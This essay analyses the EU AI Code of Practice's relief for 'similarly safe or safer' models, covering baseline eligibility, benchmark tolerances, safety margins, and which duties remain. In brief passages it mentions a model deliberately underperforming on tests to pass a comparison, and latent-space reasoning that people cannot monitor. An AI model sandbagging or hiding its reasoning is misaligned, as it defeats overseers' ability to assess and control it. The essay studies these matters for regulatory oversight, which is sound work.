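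The exception exists because no model could have completed an assessment under the Code on the day it came out. Without the exception, there would have been no baselines, and every new model would have needed outside evaluators when few were available. The exception is limited, because a new model that is clearly more capable than the best models of mid-2025 cannot use any of them as its baseline. It remains useful for smaller models, which keep improving and can now reach levels that only the largest models reached in mid-2025.

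A comparison relies on an earlier finding that the baseline's risk is acceptable, but no one needs to have made that finding for an older model. The Code relies instead on the condition that there are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that the model's risks are not acceptable.

This is better than the third draft's wording, which disqualified a model only if somebody had shown that it had a material flaw. Reasonable suspicion is now enough. If outside researchers published credible evidence that an older model gave real help with making a pathogen, disputing the findings would presumably not be enough to let the provider keep using that model as a baseline for biological risk.

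But the condition does not oblige a provider to look for problems. A provider that never tested its 2024 model for harmful manipulation has no bad test results to give it grounds for doubt. The Code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty about whether the provider has enough insight into the baseline, and for uncertainty in the comparison itself. It doesn't require one when the provider decides whether there are grounds for doubt, though that is where a margin matters most if the model is untested.

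Could an older model's clean record on the market fill the gap? It helps with common problems, which would have come to light by now, but hardly at all with rare disasters. Suppose that each model on the market causes disasters at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in n model-years is

e^(−λn).

After 20 model-years without a disaster, the yearly disaster rate per model, λ, could still be as high as 0.15, because a clean record would then have about a 5 percent chance of occurring (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). At that rate, each model would cause a disaster about every seven years, which no regulator would accept. Many developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities before July 2025, and those tests are much better evidence than the absence of disasters, but the Code does not require them for a model to serve as the baseline.

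The AI Act's August 2027 deadline for older models narrows the gap somewhat, because a Signatory that uses the Code to meet the deadline will have to assess those models. A model found to pose an unacceptable risk can no longer serve as a baseline. But a provider that withdraws a model before the deadline may never have to assess it, and Appendix 2.1 requires only that the model was once placed on the market. Read literally, the Code allows a retired model from 2024 to serve as a baseline indefinitely.

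So the condition deals well with known problems but badly with unknown ones. The exception was a sensible way to get the system started, but the drafters should have set it to expire in August 2027. By then, a provider that wants to keep relying on an old model will have had two years to assess it.

### Sufficient visibility, and who can use someone else's model

A provider must have "sufficient visibility" into the relevant details of its baseline's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) and safeguards. The Code assumes that a provider has this for every model it developed. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the provider has all the information it would need for the full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. A provider with less information may still argue that it knows enough, but it must allow a wide margin for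 what it doesn't know.

That argument will rarely succeed for a rival's closed model. Anyone who pays for access can run benchmarks, but they usually cannot see the model's architecture, test a version without safeguards or tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or a separate filter. Few companies would give a competitor this information. Business partners might share it, for instance if one hosts the other's model under licence. The Code's recitals also favour agreements to share information relevant to risk assessment.

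To use a rival's recent model as the baseline, a provider must also know that the rival completed its assessment and sent its report to the AI Office. The AI Office has to keep such information confidential, so the provider would have to learn this from the rival directly or from something it has published.

Models with downloadable weights are more promising. Under the third draft, fully open-source models counted as sufficiently visible, but the final text has no such rule. A company that downloads the weights can run any tests it likes, but it often lacks the training data and the developer's own test results, both of which can matter. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list reviews of training data as one way to gather information about a risk, because the data may contain signs of poisoning or tampering.

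A provider using an open-weight baseline will therefore often have to argue that it knows enough without them. This should be easier for cyber offence, where the provider can measure the model's skills directly, than for loss of control, where a dangerous tendency might appear only in situations the tests did not cover.

For open-weight models released after July 2025, the full-assessment requirement is often the greater obstacle. A developer that has not signed the Code has little reason to follow its process or write a Model Report in the required form. Meta has not signed, so a new open-weight model from Meta would normally be ineligible, while one that was in the EU before the cut-off could qualify. The text does not specify who must carry out the assessment, so a Signatory could perhaps assess Meta's model and submit the report itself. That would cost about as much as fully assessing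 its own model, so it would make sense only for a company planning several models on the same base.

| Possible baseline | Released in the EU before 10 July 2025, or fully assessed? | Sufficient visibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own older model | Yes, by date | Assumed |
| Provider's own newer model | Yes, once assessed, accepted and reported | Assumed |
| Rival's closed model | By date, or if the rival assessed and reported it | Rarely, unless the rival shares its parameters and other information |
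| Older open-weight model | Yes, by date | Often arguable, assumed only with all the other information needed |
| Newer open-weight model from a company outside the Code | Normally no | Often arguable, but of no use without an assessment |

In practice, most baselines will be the provider's own models. This favours large companies, which already have several assessed models. A newcomer's first systemic-risk model will usually need the ordinary treatment, even if it is far weaker than models its competitors have already assessed. This disadvantage follows from the purpose of the condition, since a provider cannot carefully compare its model with one it can barely examine.

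### Doubts about a single risk

A model is a safe reference model only "with regard to a systemic risk", but the conditions for that status are less clearly limited to a single risk. They require that "the systemic risks stemming from the model", in the plural, have been judged acceptable, and that there are no grounds to believe otherwise.

Suppose the developer of the three models discovers that the largest is far more persuasive than tests suggested. On a literal reading, that model is no longer a valid baseline for any risk, including cyber offence, even though nobody has learned anything new about its hacking skills. On a narrower reading, it stops being a valid baseline only for manipulation. The narrower reading fits the opening words better and avoids pointless retesting. Still, the developer should ask why its tests missed the problem. If the cause was weak elicitation (too little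 effort to draw out what the model could do), the tests for cyber offence may have the same fault, in which case there are grounds for doubt about both risks.

### Whether a model that used the relief can become a baseline

Suppose the developer has fully assessed its largest model and cleared the middle one by comparing the two. The EU Code does not directly address whether the developer may then clear the smallest model by comparing it with the middle one, and its wording supports either answer. SB 1047's drafts expressly allowed such a comparison.

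On the strict reading, the middle model cannot be a baseline. Unless it is old enough for the exception, a baseline must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". Under Appendix 2.2, if the largest model loses its baseline status and the developer finds no replacement, the developer must complete all the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process for the middle model. A model with those parts still to do has not completed the full process. The drafting history also supports the strict reading. The European Commission's March text required an originator to have gone through the process "as per this Code", which could include any shortcuts the Code allowed, whereas the final wording requires the *full* process.

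The lenient reading starts from Measure 1.2, which requires Signatories to carry out the full process before they place any model on the market, with no exception for similarly safe or safer models. If using the relief left the process incomplete, the developer would break the Code by releasing the middle model, and the relief would be useless. "Full" must therefore mean all four steps, carried out as the Code prescribes for the model in question. A provider that looks for outside evaluators and finds none also omits part of the usual testing, but it has presumably still completed the process. It would also be odd to accept an unassessed model from 2024 as a baseline but reject one that its provider had examined and reported under the Code.

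The strict reading is probably better, though the argument from Measure 1.2 is good. Under its recitals, the Code should be interpreted in light of its aim, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. If a baseline model can itself be accepted by comparison with another model, small errors can build up along the chain of comparisons, as they could have under SB 1047's drafts.

The strict reading would also add little burden for the developer, who already has the largest model's results and can compare the smallest model with the largest directly, which satisfies both readings. It would mainly exclude models that pass against the middle model but fail against the largest, and those should be excluded.

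The choice matters more to other companies. Suppose the developer keeps its largest model closed but publishes the weights of the middle one, and a second company builds a new systemic-risk model on those weights. The second company can examine the middle model closely but knows little about the largest. On the lenient reading, it may be able to use the middle model as its baseline. On the strict reading, it cannot use either model unless someone completes the parts of the assessment that the developer skipped for the middle one. The developer is best placed to do this but has little reason to pay for tests that would mainly help a competitor.

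## How the new model is compared with the baseline

A provider that has a safe reference model compares the new model with it under Appendix 2.2 of the EU Code. It does this separately for each systemic risk, and the new model must meet three criteria:

- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the baseline on any relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error; and
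- the provider knows of no difference between the models that could materially raise the risk, and has no other good reason to think that the risk is higher.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, illustrates the idea with Anthropic's Claude models, which come in large (Opus), medium (Sonnet) and small (Haiku) sizes. If Anthropic trains all three at once, can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two "similar mitigations", it has little left to do for them.

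Belonging to the same family as the baseline doesn't show that a new model is no riskier, so the provider has to go through the criteria for each model. A Sonnet model trained a year after an Opus model might well beat it at programming, and a Haiku model that costs far less to run might attract many more users.

### New ways for harm to happen

Before turning to benchmarks, the provider must work out which systemic risks the new model could pose, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then writes what the Code calls systemic risk scenarios, which describe how each risk might lead to harm.

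METR's sample policy, updated after the final Code came out, gives several examples. In one, an AI system maps a power grid's networks and attacks several substations at once, causing outages of more than a week. In another, someone with basic knowledge of biology makes a dangerous pathogen by following a model's step-by-step guidance.

Suppose the baseline can only answer questions in a chat window, while the new model can operate a computer. The new model could carry out much of an attack on a power grid, whereas the baseline could only advise a human attacker. This is a materially different scenario, even if both models have equal knowledge of power grids.

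Whether a new model adds a scenario to the baseline's depends largely on how the provider writes its scenarios. If the baseline's scenario is that someone uses the model for a cyberattack, no new model will add a different one. If it specifies the software under attack, almost every new model will. The Code requires only an appropriate number of scenarios and an appropriate level of detail. Campos said in August 2025 that companies other than Meta had almost never published the scenarios they worried about, and expected the Code to make them more systematic. The AI Office and Signatories discussed part of this problem at the third meeting of their joint taskforce, where they considered how companies should identify scenarios for harmful manipulation, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

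Read literally, this criterion excludes a model whose scenarios differ from the baseline's but are no worse. For example, a voice model might make telephone fraud possible for the first time but be much less persuasive than its text-only baseline. Excluding such a model is reasonable, though it seems harsh, because benchmarks chosen for the old scenario may be of little use for assessing the new one.

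If the baseline model came out before July 2025, its provider may never have written scenarios for it, and would then have to write them before comparing the new model with it.

### Benchmark scores

Write s(m, b) for the score of model m on benchmark b, where a higher score means a more capable model, and ε for the negligible margin of error. The new model must satisfy

s(new, b) ≤ s(reference, b) + ε

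for every relevant benchmark b. A large drop on one benchmark therefore does not make up for a rise on another.

The benchmarks must be "light-weight", presumably meaning quick and cheap for a provider to run, such as a set of questions that a computer marks. They must also be at least state of the art, which the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice.

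Light-weight benchmarks must meet the Code's detailed standards for testing, unlike the "lighter-touch" evaluations that providers carry out during training. This is because the provider has to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which incorporates those standards. The provider's elicitation must be at least as good as that of the people likely to misuse the model. Its results must also be accurate and reproducible. The glossary suggests that the provider can show this by using large samples, repeating runs and keeping test questions out of the training data.

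A fair comparison also needs the same set-up for both models. If testers give the baseline ten attempts at each problem and the new model only one, the new model will look weaker than it is. Refusals can have the same effect, because a new model with stricter safety training may decline biology questions that it could answer. The Code gives testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and a sensible provider will compare those versions of both models.

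A provider can seldom rely on another company's published scores. Biological evaluations from different companies are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research institute GovAI. The provider would therefore have to test both the new model and the accepted one itself.

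Published copies of Appendix 2.2 differ on which benchmarks count. In the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the European Commission's chapter, the benchmarks must measure both general and risk-specific capabilities. Another copy requires only that they be "relevant", but lists more differences to consider under the last criterion, including architecture and affordances. A cautious provider will follow the stricter wording on each point.

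### A smaller sibling and a coding specialist

Suppose a fully assessed baseline scores 62 on a biology benchmark, 48 on cyber and 55 on manipulation. Its provider has two new models, a smaller sibling trained the same way and a specialist with extra training on code. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error (a typical random error) of 2 points, and the provider treats increases of up to 2 points as negligible. These figures, and those in the calculations below, are invented.

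| Benchmark | Baseline | Smaller sibling | Coding specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 62 | 55, passes | 50, passes |
| Cyber | 48 | 49, passes within the tolerance | 57, fails |
| Manipulation | 55 | 51, passes | 49, passes |

The sibling passes all three benchmarks, though it passes the cyber one only with the tolerance. The specialist fails the cyber benchmark by a wide margin, so it needs the ordinary treatment for that risk. It can still qualify for lighter duties on biology and manipulation if it meets the other criteria. Neither model qualifies for lighter duties on loss of control yet, because the provider has no scores for that risk.

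The specialist's result for biology also depends on which copy of the appendix is right. If general benchmarks count towards every risk and one of them is a programming test, the specialist's higher score on that test could disqualify it for biology and manipulation as well. If the benchmarks only have to be relevant to the risk, the provider can argue that programming has little to do with making a pathogen. That result seems more sensible for this model, but general skills still matter, because a model that has become better at planning may be more help with any complicated project, including dangerous ones.

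### Why the tolerance decides the outcome

A condition that covers every benchmark, as in SB 1047's early drafts, can exclude models that are no more capable than the baseline. Suppose the new model is exactly as capable as the baseline, or even an exact copy of it, and both are tested on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. With no tolerance, the new model has about an even chance of passing on each benchmark, so it passes all ten with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand.

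A wider tolerance solves this problem but lets through some models that should fail. One example is a model that is far weaker than the baseline on nine benchmarks and 5 points stronger on the tenth. If the errors are normally distributed with standard error σ, the equally capable model passes with probability Φ(ε/σ)^10, and the model with one strength passes with probability Φ((ε − 5)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 2 points, the probabilities are as follows.

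| Tolerance ε | Equally capable model passes all ten | Model with one 5-point strength passes all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 points | 18% | 7% |
| 4 points | 79% | 31% |
| 6 points | 99% | 69% |

None of these tolerances is satisfactory. At 2 points, the provider rejects most models that are no more capable than the baseline, and at 6 points it accepts most models with a real extra strength. Measuring more precisely works much better. If the error comes from chance variation between runs, running every test four times halves it to 1 point. With a tolerance of 3 points, the equally capable model then passes 99 percent of the time, and the model with one extra strength passes only 2 percent of the time.

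Some benchmarks are hard to make precise. On a set of 40 long hacking tasks, solving one more task raises the score by 2.5 points, so even the smallest increase exceeds a 2-point tolerance. A quiz with a thousand questions is much more precise, but answering questions about hacking is very different from breaking into a system.

The Code does not fix the number of benchmarks either. With only one benchmark, an equally capable model passes half the time even without a tolerance, and a single benchmark is more likely to miss an area where the new model is stronger than the baseline. A provider could therefore improve its model's chances of passing by using few benchmarks. The main obstacle is the requirement to include all the relevant ones.

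### Small increases that are real

The tolerance applies when the new model's score may be higher only by chance. Under a separate rule in the Code, the provider may disregard a real but minor increase in capability if it does not materially raise the systemic risk.

To use this rule, the provider needs evidence beyond the score. It might show that the new model gained only on easy questions whose answers are in any textbook. The provider should also consider the new model's gains together, since ten minor gains at different stages of an attack could add up to a substantial one.

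A minor increase can matter a good deal if the baseline was close to a threshold. In METR's sample policy, a model reaches a higher risk tier for cyber offence once it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. A rise from 48 to 51 percent would therefore move the model into that tier and oblige the developer to add safeguards.

The stricter reading of Appendix 2.1 would largely prevent minor increases from adding up over a chain of comparisons.

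### Differences that the scores miss

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test. The last criterion also covers what the model tends to do (its propensities), what it has access to and how well its safeguards work.

Suppose the smaller sibling gets a web browser and the ability to run code, neither of which the baseline had. If its cyber score of 49 comes from a test without these tools, that score is no longer good evidence. The provider must at least repeat the test with the tools, and it may also find a new risk scenario.

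Suppose instead that the provider leaves out the baseline's filter for dangerous biology questions to make the sibling cheaper to run. The sibling scores lower on biology, 55 against 62, but its users can get answers that the baseline's filter would block. For anyone who can't get round that filter, the sibling is more useful for making a pathogen. It would probably fail the comparison for biology despite its lower score, so the similar safeguards in Campos's illustration are essential.

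A change in who can use the model may have the same effect. GovAI notes that biological evaluations have mostly covered standard external release, and have covered settings such as trusted access programmes less consistently. If the provider lets selected researchers use the sibling without filters, it can't rely on a comparison made for the public version. Publishing the sibling's weights would be an even bigger change, since anyone could then try to train the safeguards away.

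A new model with a different architecture might match its baseline on every benchmark and still be harder to control. For example, METR's sample policy advises developers not to scale up architectures that let a model reason in a "continuous latent space", meaning in internal numbers instead of readable text, because people cannot monitor such reasoning.

Price is easier to overlook. The Code lists scalability and the number of users among the sources of systemic risk, and a smaller model is usually cheaper to run. Suppose that the baseline finds a usable software flaw in 4 percent of attempts and the sibling in 2 percent, but the sibling costs a tenth as much. An attacker who can afford 10 attempts with the baseline can afford 100 with the sibling. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

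1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 34% with the baseline, and

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% with the sibling.

A model that is half as good at each attempt can be far more dangerous for the same money if it is cheap enough to make many more attempts. This is a problem for the idea that a smaller member of a model family is safer. A provider can address it by testing both models with the same budget instead of the same number of attempts. The Code's elicitation standards already mention adjusting the computing power a model uses during a test.

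The criterion covers only "known" differences, so a model can pass if its dangerous tendencies are hidden or if it deliberately does badly on tests. But the provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher. The provider could not dismiss credible reports of dangerous behaviour just because it did not yet know which difference between the models was responsible.

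### The safety margin

The Code requires providers to include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty when they apply the benchmark and known-differences criteria. Its examples of sources of uncertainty are a lack of information about the baseline and measurement errors. It does not require a margin for the scenario criterion, although providers can easily be wrong about that too.

The margin seems to conflict with the tolerance. Under the tolerance, measurement error is a reason to accept a slightly higher score, but under the margin it is a reason to require a lower one. The best way to reconcile them is to read "negligible" strictly, so that the tolerance covers only very small differences, however imprecise the provider's tests are. A provider with imprecise tests must then either test more precisely or show that its model is clearly weaker.

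Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new drug is not appreciably worse than an old one, and they use what is called a non-inferiority test. Let d be the new model's score minus the baseline's, σ the standard error of that difference, and Δ the largest increase that the provider can show to be harmless. The new model passes if

d + 1.645σ ≤ Δ.

The provider can then be about 95 percent confident that any true increase is no larger than Δ. This test is a natural way to combine the margin with the allowance for minor increases, though the Code does not prescribe it.

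Suppose the provider can justify a Δ of 3 points for each risk. The smaller sibling passes on biology, where −7 + 3.3 = −3.7, and on manipulation, where −4 + 3.3 = −0.7. It fails on cyber, where 1 + 3.3 = 4.3, which is above 3, although it passed under the simple tolerance of 2 points. If the provider then runs the cyber test four times as often and the difference is still 1 point, the sum falls to 2.6 and the sibling passes.

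Under the opposite rule, a model would fail only if its score were *significantly* higher than the baseline's. With a standard error of 2 points, even a model that scored 3 points higher would pass. Worse, a provider could get more models through by testing them less carefully.

More runs reduce only random error. If the baseline was trained on a benchmark's questions, its score will be too high however often the provider repeats the test, and the new model will be judged against a level of capability that the baseline doesn't have. The margin has to allow for this separately. For ordinary assessments, the European Commission's chapter requires a margin that also covers improvements after testing, weak elicitation and safeguards that users get round. It is unclear whether the margin for comparisons must cover all of these. METR's sample policy uses the same margins for comparisons as for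 ordinary assessments, which seems right because a new model assessed by comparison can also improve after the test.

Another METR template, for developers well behind the frontier, makes the margin part of its criterion. To count as safe under the template's simpler measures, a model must, among other things, score "substantially lower" on low-cost benchmarks than the frontier models of early 2024 and human experts. A rule like this would exclude the sibling because of its cyber scores, without any dispute over small differences. But it would also exclude many harmless models that the EU drafters evidently wanted to include, because they are about as capable as their baselines.

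### Words the Code leaves open

The glossary does not define "light-weight", "relevant", "negligible", "minor", "material" or "sufficiently wide". In the example, the sibling's result on cyber depends on what counts as negligible and as a sufficiently wide margin, and the specialist's result on biology depends on what counts as relevant.

Some vagueness is unavoidable, because a fixed tolerance of 2 points would be too generous for a very precise quiz and too strict for a set of 40 tasks. But the provider is the first to interpret the vague terms, and it saves money if it interprets them generously.

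Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this is a wider problem with frontier safety. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. These decisions shape a model's safety profile, but nobody compels providers to disclose them as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For Appendix 2.2, it would be useful to know at least which benchmarks a provider considered and rejected, and how it chose its tolerance and margin. The provider should also fix these choices before it sees any scores, because if it already knows its model scored 49 against 48, it can easily find reasons for a tolerance of 2.

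The European Commission could also narrow the choices by publishing an interpretation, as it did for another part of the chapter in *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which covers who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. That report interprets the text from its wording, context and purpose, and ends with practical recommendations and a checklist. The same approach would suit Appendix 2.2. Given the chapter's purpose, it would probably lead to a small tolerance, and a wide margin where evidence is limited.

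### Which cheap benchmarks track the four risks

Comparing two models requires less of a benchmark than an ordinary assessment does. METR warns that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto a model's capacity for real-world harm, so a provider cannot tell from a cyber score of 48 how much damage a model could do. But for a comparison, the provider only needs to know which model is more dangerous, and a benchmark is good enough for that if more dangerous models reliably score higher on it.

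How far it can rely on this depends on the correlation, ρ, between differences in score and differences in actual danger. If both follow a normal distribution, the model with the lower score is also the less dangerous one with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

This probability is 86 percent if ρ is 0.9 but only 67 percent if ρ is 0.5. A larger gap in the scores raises it, to 88 percent when ρ is 0.5 and the gap is two standard deviations. A provider with a poor benchmark should therefore require a much larger gap than one with a good benchmark.

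In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) reviewed the available tests for the Commission's Joint Research Centre and found that they were much more mature for some of the four risks that every provider must assess than for others.

Tests for cyber offence were the most mature. They cover offensive skills, the abuse of code interpreters and autonomous attacks. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, draws on industry standards to measure several kinds of cyber risk. METR's sample policy also suggests CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. A low-effort comparison is most credible for cyber offence, though the most realistic tests may take more effort.

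For chemical and biological weapons, the benchmarks METR suggests include a set of virology questions and a test of whether models understand laboratory protocols. These measure knowledge more directly than practical help to an attacker. METR also uses such benchmarks to *raise* a developer's duties. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had decided as a precaution that their models might give serious help with biological weapons. METR's sample policy presumes the same of any model with similar scores, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory study, shows otherwise.

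Vanschoren describes tests for harmful manipulation as at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. OpenDeception uses simulated conversations on topics such as telephone fraud and emotional deception. Neither measures the large-scale or high-stakes manipulation that the Code addresses. In the invented example, the sibling's lower manipulation score is therefore weaker evidence than its lower biology score, even before considering the size of the gaps.

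Tests for loss of control were also at an early stage. One measure, developed by METR, is the length of task that an AI agent can complete by itself half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It indicates how much a model can do without help, but not whether the model would resist correction. Several of the other tests that METR lists for this risk are not light-weight, because they involve replicating AI research or competing with human experts at it.

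A provider may find no suitable light-weight benchmark for loss of control. The safer reading of the Code is that such a provider cannot make the comparison and must use the ordinary process for that risk. The drafters cannot have intended the literal reading, under which the new model would pass because a provider with no scores has no score above the baseline's.

One survey that Vanschoren cites covers 144 safety tests, but many concern other problems, such as social bias or toxic language, and many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is more useful here. It tests how well models resist dangerous requests in 12 categories, and some of its prompts are private so that developers can't train on them. Many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. Since the test measures how a model responds to such requests more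 than what it can do, it can help a provider find differences in propensities and safeguards that capability scores miss.

Vanschoren also proposes a quick first screen for deciding which models need extensive safety testing. Even models with modest general capabilities would be tested briefly for manipulation and loss of control, for instance in simulated chats with users. A provider relying on Appendix 2.2 would be wise to do the same, because a lower capability score is weakest as evidence that these two risks are low.

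Benchmarks also go out of date as models improve. If the baseline scores 98 out of 100 and a much more capable model scores 99, the difference looks negligible only because the test has no harder questions. Vanschoren suggests reviewing safety benchmarks about every six months. Each time a provider adopts a new benchmark, it has to test both the baseline and the new model on it.

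## Which duties fall away and which remain

California's drafts would have freed an exempt developer from safeguards such as cybersecurity protections and a shutdown capability. The EU relief leaves safeguards in place and mainly reduces outside scrutiny. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the provider of a similarly safe or safer model can release it without independent evaluation and without publishing a summary of its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office.

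### The four reliefs

| Duty | Normal rule | Relaxed rule | Risks for which the model must qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, unless the provider searches early and finds none | No outside evaluation | The risk in question |
| Outside access after release (Measure 3.5) | An adequate number of independent evaluators get free access to the most capable version, the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought (the model's written reasoning) | No free access | The risk in question |
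| Regular updates (Measure 7.6) | The provider updates the Model Report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable | No six-monthly update | Every identified risk |
| Publication (Measure 10.2) | The provider publishes summaries of its Model Reports and its Framework (its general safety policy) where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | No summary of this model's report, and none of the Framework if all the provider's models qualify | Not stated |

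Losing free access after release also affects evaluators' legal position. A provider that grants this access promises not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or findings, as long as they follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. An outsider who tests a similarly safe model through an ordinary paid account probably can't rely on these protections.

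Relief from six-monthly updates makes no difference to most smaller siblings of large models, because they aren't among their provider's most capable models and so don't owe the updates anyway. The relief matters more for a model that roughly matches its baseline, such as a cheaper successor to a model the provider has withdrawn.

The Framework relief will also seldom apply, because a company that fully assesses its largest model and keeps selling it has at least one model that normally doesn't qualify. The relief would help a company whose models are all weaker than another company's baseline, or than an old model of its own that it no longer sells.

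### What Measure 10.2 leaves unsaid

A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer only with regard to a particular risk, but Measure 10.2 doesn't state which risks count. Read literally, it might excuse a provider from publishing anything once its model qualifies for a single risk. Measure 7.6 gives this reading some support because, unlike Measure 10.2, it expressly refers to "each identified systemic risk".

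It makes sense to let the provider leave out the risks for which the model qualifies and require it to summarise the rest. If qualifying on one risk removed the whole duty, a provider could withhold its summary of a serious cyber risk because the model was no better than the baseline at biology. Requiring a partial summary also fits the opening words of the Measure, in the European Commission's chapter, which call for publication "if and insofar as necessary". A stricter reading, under which the provider must publish the whole summary if the model fails to qualify on any risk, is also defensible and would be easier for the public to follow.

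### A model that qualifies for three risks out of four

The coding specialist in the earlier example failed the comparison for cyber offence. Suppose it qualifies for biological and related weapons and for manipulation. Suppose also that its provider finds suitable tests for loss of control and the model qualifies there too, which is optimistic for a model that has become better at programming. Because of the cyber result, the provider still owes the following:

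- Before release, outside evaluators must test the model for cyber offence, unless the provider cannot find any.
- After release, outside evaluators must get free access to study its cyber risk, including access to the version with the fewest cyber safeguards.
- If the model is among the provider's most capable, the provider must update its Model Report every six months. The update covers all four risks, because this relief is lost entirely if the model fails on one.
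- The provider must publish a summary of at least the cyber findings and safeguards, so far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

Providers must also look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. A provider that identifies a fifth, such as a risk to democratic processes, needs a comparison for that risk too before it can stop the six-monthly updates, and there may be no suitable benchmark. This gives providers a mild incentive to keep their lists of risks short, although the Code requires a structured search.

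### What every model still owes

Even a model that qualifies for every risk remains subject to most of the safety chapter. Its provider must still do the following:

- **Identify risks.** It compiles a list of possible systemic risks and writes scenarios for each one it identifies.
- **Evaluate the model internally.** The tests must meet the Code's ordinary standards and include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The provider must also model and estimate each risk.
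- **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** If they are not, it may not release the model.
- **Maintain safeguards.** Safety measures must withstand attempts to get round them, and the provider must protect the model against theft unless a separate exemption for models weaker than an open-weight one applies.
- **File a Model Report.** The AI Office normally receives it by the day of release, with an added justification of the comparison.
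- **Update the report after important changes.** New tools, a serious incident or better test methods can all make an update necessary. If the provider itself changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.
- **Monitor the model and report serious incidents.** The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

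The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years after release and incident records for at least five. Wrongly claiming that a model is similarly safe is less dangerous than wrongly exempting one would have been in California, because the model still has safeguards and its provider still monitors it for problems.

### How much of the baseline's assessment carries over

In the Claude illustration, Campos said that a company that had shown Opus to be safe would have "very few specific things to do" on Sonnet and Haiku. This understates the company's duties, since everything in the list above applies to each model. But it could be right about the effort involved, if the company can reuse most of its work on Opus.

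Much of that work carries over. The company's Framework and its criteria for acceptable risk apply to all its models. Literature reviews, expert interviews and forecasts aren't tied to one model. Most risk scenarios will be the same, because a sibling model with materially different scenarios wouldn't qualify for lighter duties. The company can run the same test software on every model, and it can file a single Model Report for several models if readers need one assessment to understand another.

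It is less clear whether the company can reuse test *results*. Under Measure 1.2, a provider need not duplicate parts of "the model's previous" assessments that are still appropriate, but a newly trained sibling has no previous assessments. The company can probably reuse Opus's results for a quantized copy, because the glossary allows one model to have many versions and the copy probably counts as a version of Opus.

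Campos's reading has some support in the text. Recital (c) does not limit the principle of not duplicating assessments to assessments of the same model. Appendix 2.2 also refers to parts of the process that a provider has "exempted and/or reduced". The word "reduced" suggests that the drafters expected some duties to become lighter rather than disappear.

The drafting history supports the opposite view. The third draft expressly let a provider that derived a new model from an older one reuse the older model's test results, but the final text has no such rule. Measure 3.2 also requires evaluations of the model itself, and a recital can guide how that duty is interpreted but can hardly cancel it. On balance, the company must test Sonnet and Haiku, but it can test them less deeply where the risk is plainly low.

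Recital (a) allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose that this could work by starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. The group includes Campos, as well as AI Office staff writing in a personal capacity.

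For cyber risk, their example of a cheap test is HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the sections of code that contain a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find and exploit flaws in real software. Success is much weaker evidence that a model could do so, because a real attacker has no such hints. If the model succeeds, an evaluator would move on to BountyBench, which is closer to the work of security experts, or to CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

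This approach saves the most work for a model that is far from dangerous. It saves little for a sibling almost as capable as a strong baseline, because both will probably pass the easy screening test. The sibling's provider then can't cite a failed test as evidence of low risk, even though the sibling may well be no riskier than the baseline.

### The size of the relief

The developer with three models and four risks needs 12 tests by outside evaluators, one for each combination of model and risk, and another 12 by internal teams. If each test takes one team 20 business days, the Code's guideline, the ordinary process takes roughly 480 team-days.

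| Case | Internal rounds | Outside rounds | Team-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relief | 12 | 12 | 480 |
| Both smaller models qualify for every risk | 12 | 4 | 320 |
| They qualify, and the developer also reuses its internal results for the largest model | 4 | 4 | 160 |

The relief written into the Code saves a third of the testing time. Campos's disputed reading would save the same amount again if it allowed the developer to reuse all its internal results. If the developer ran lighter internal tests on the smaller models instead, testing would take between 160 and 320 team-days in total.

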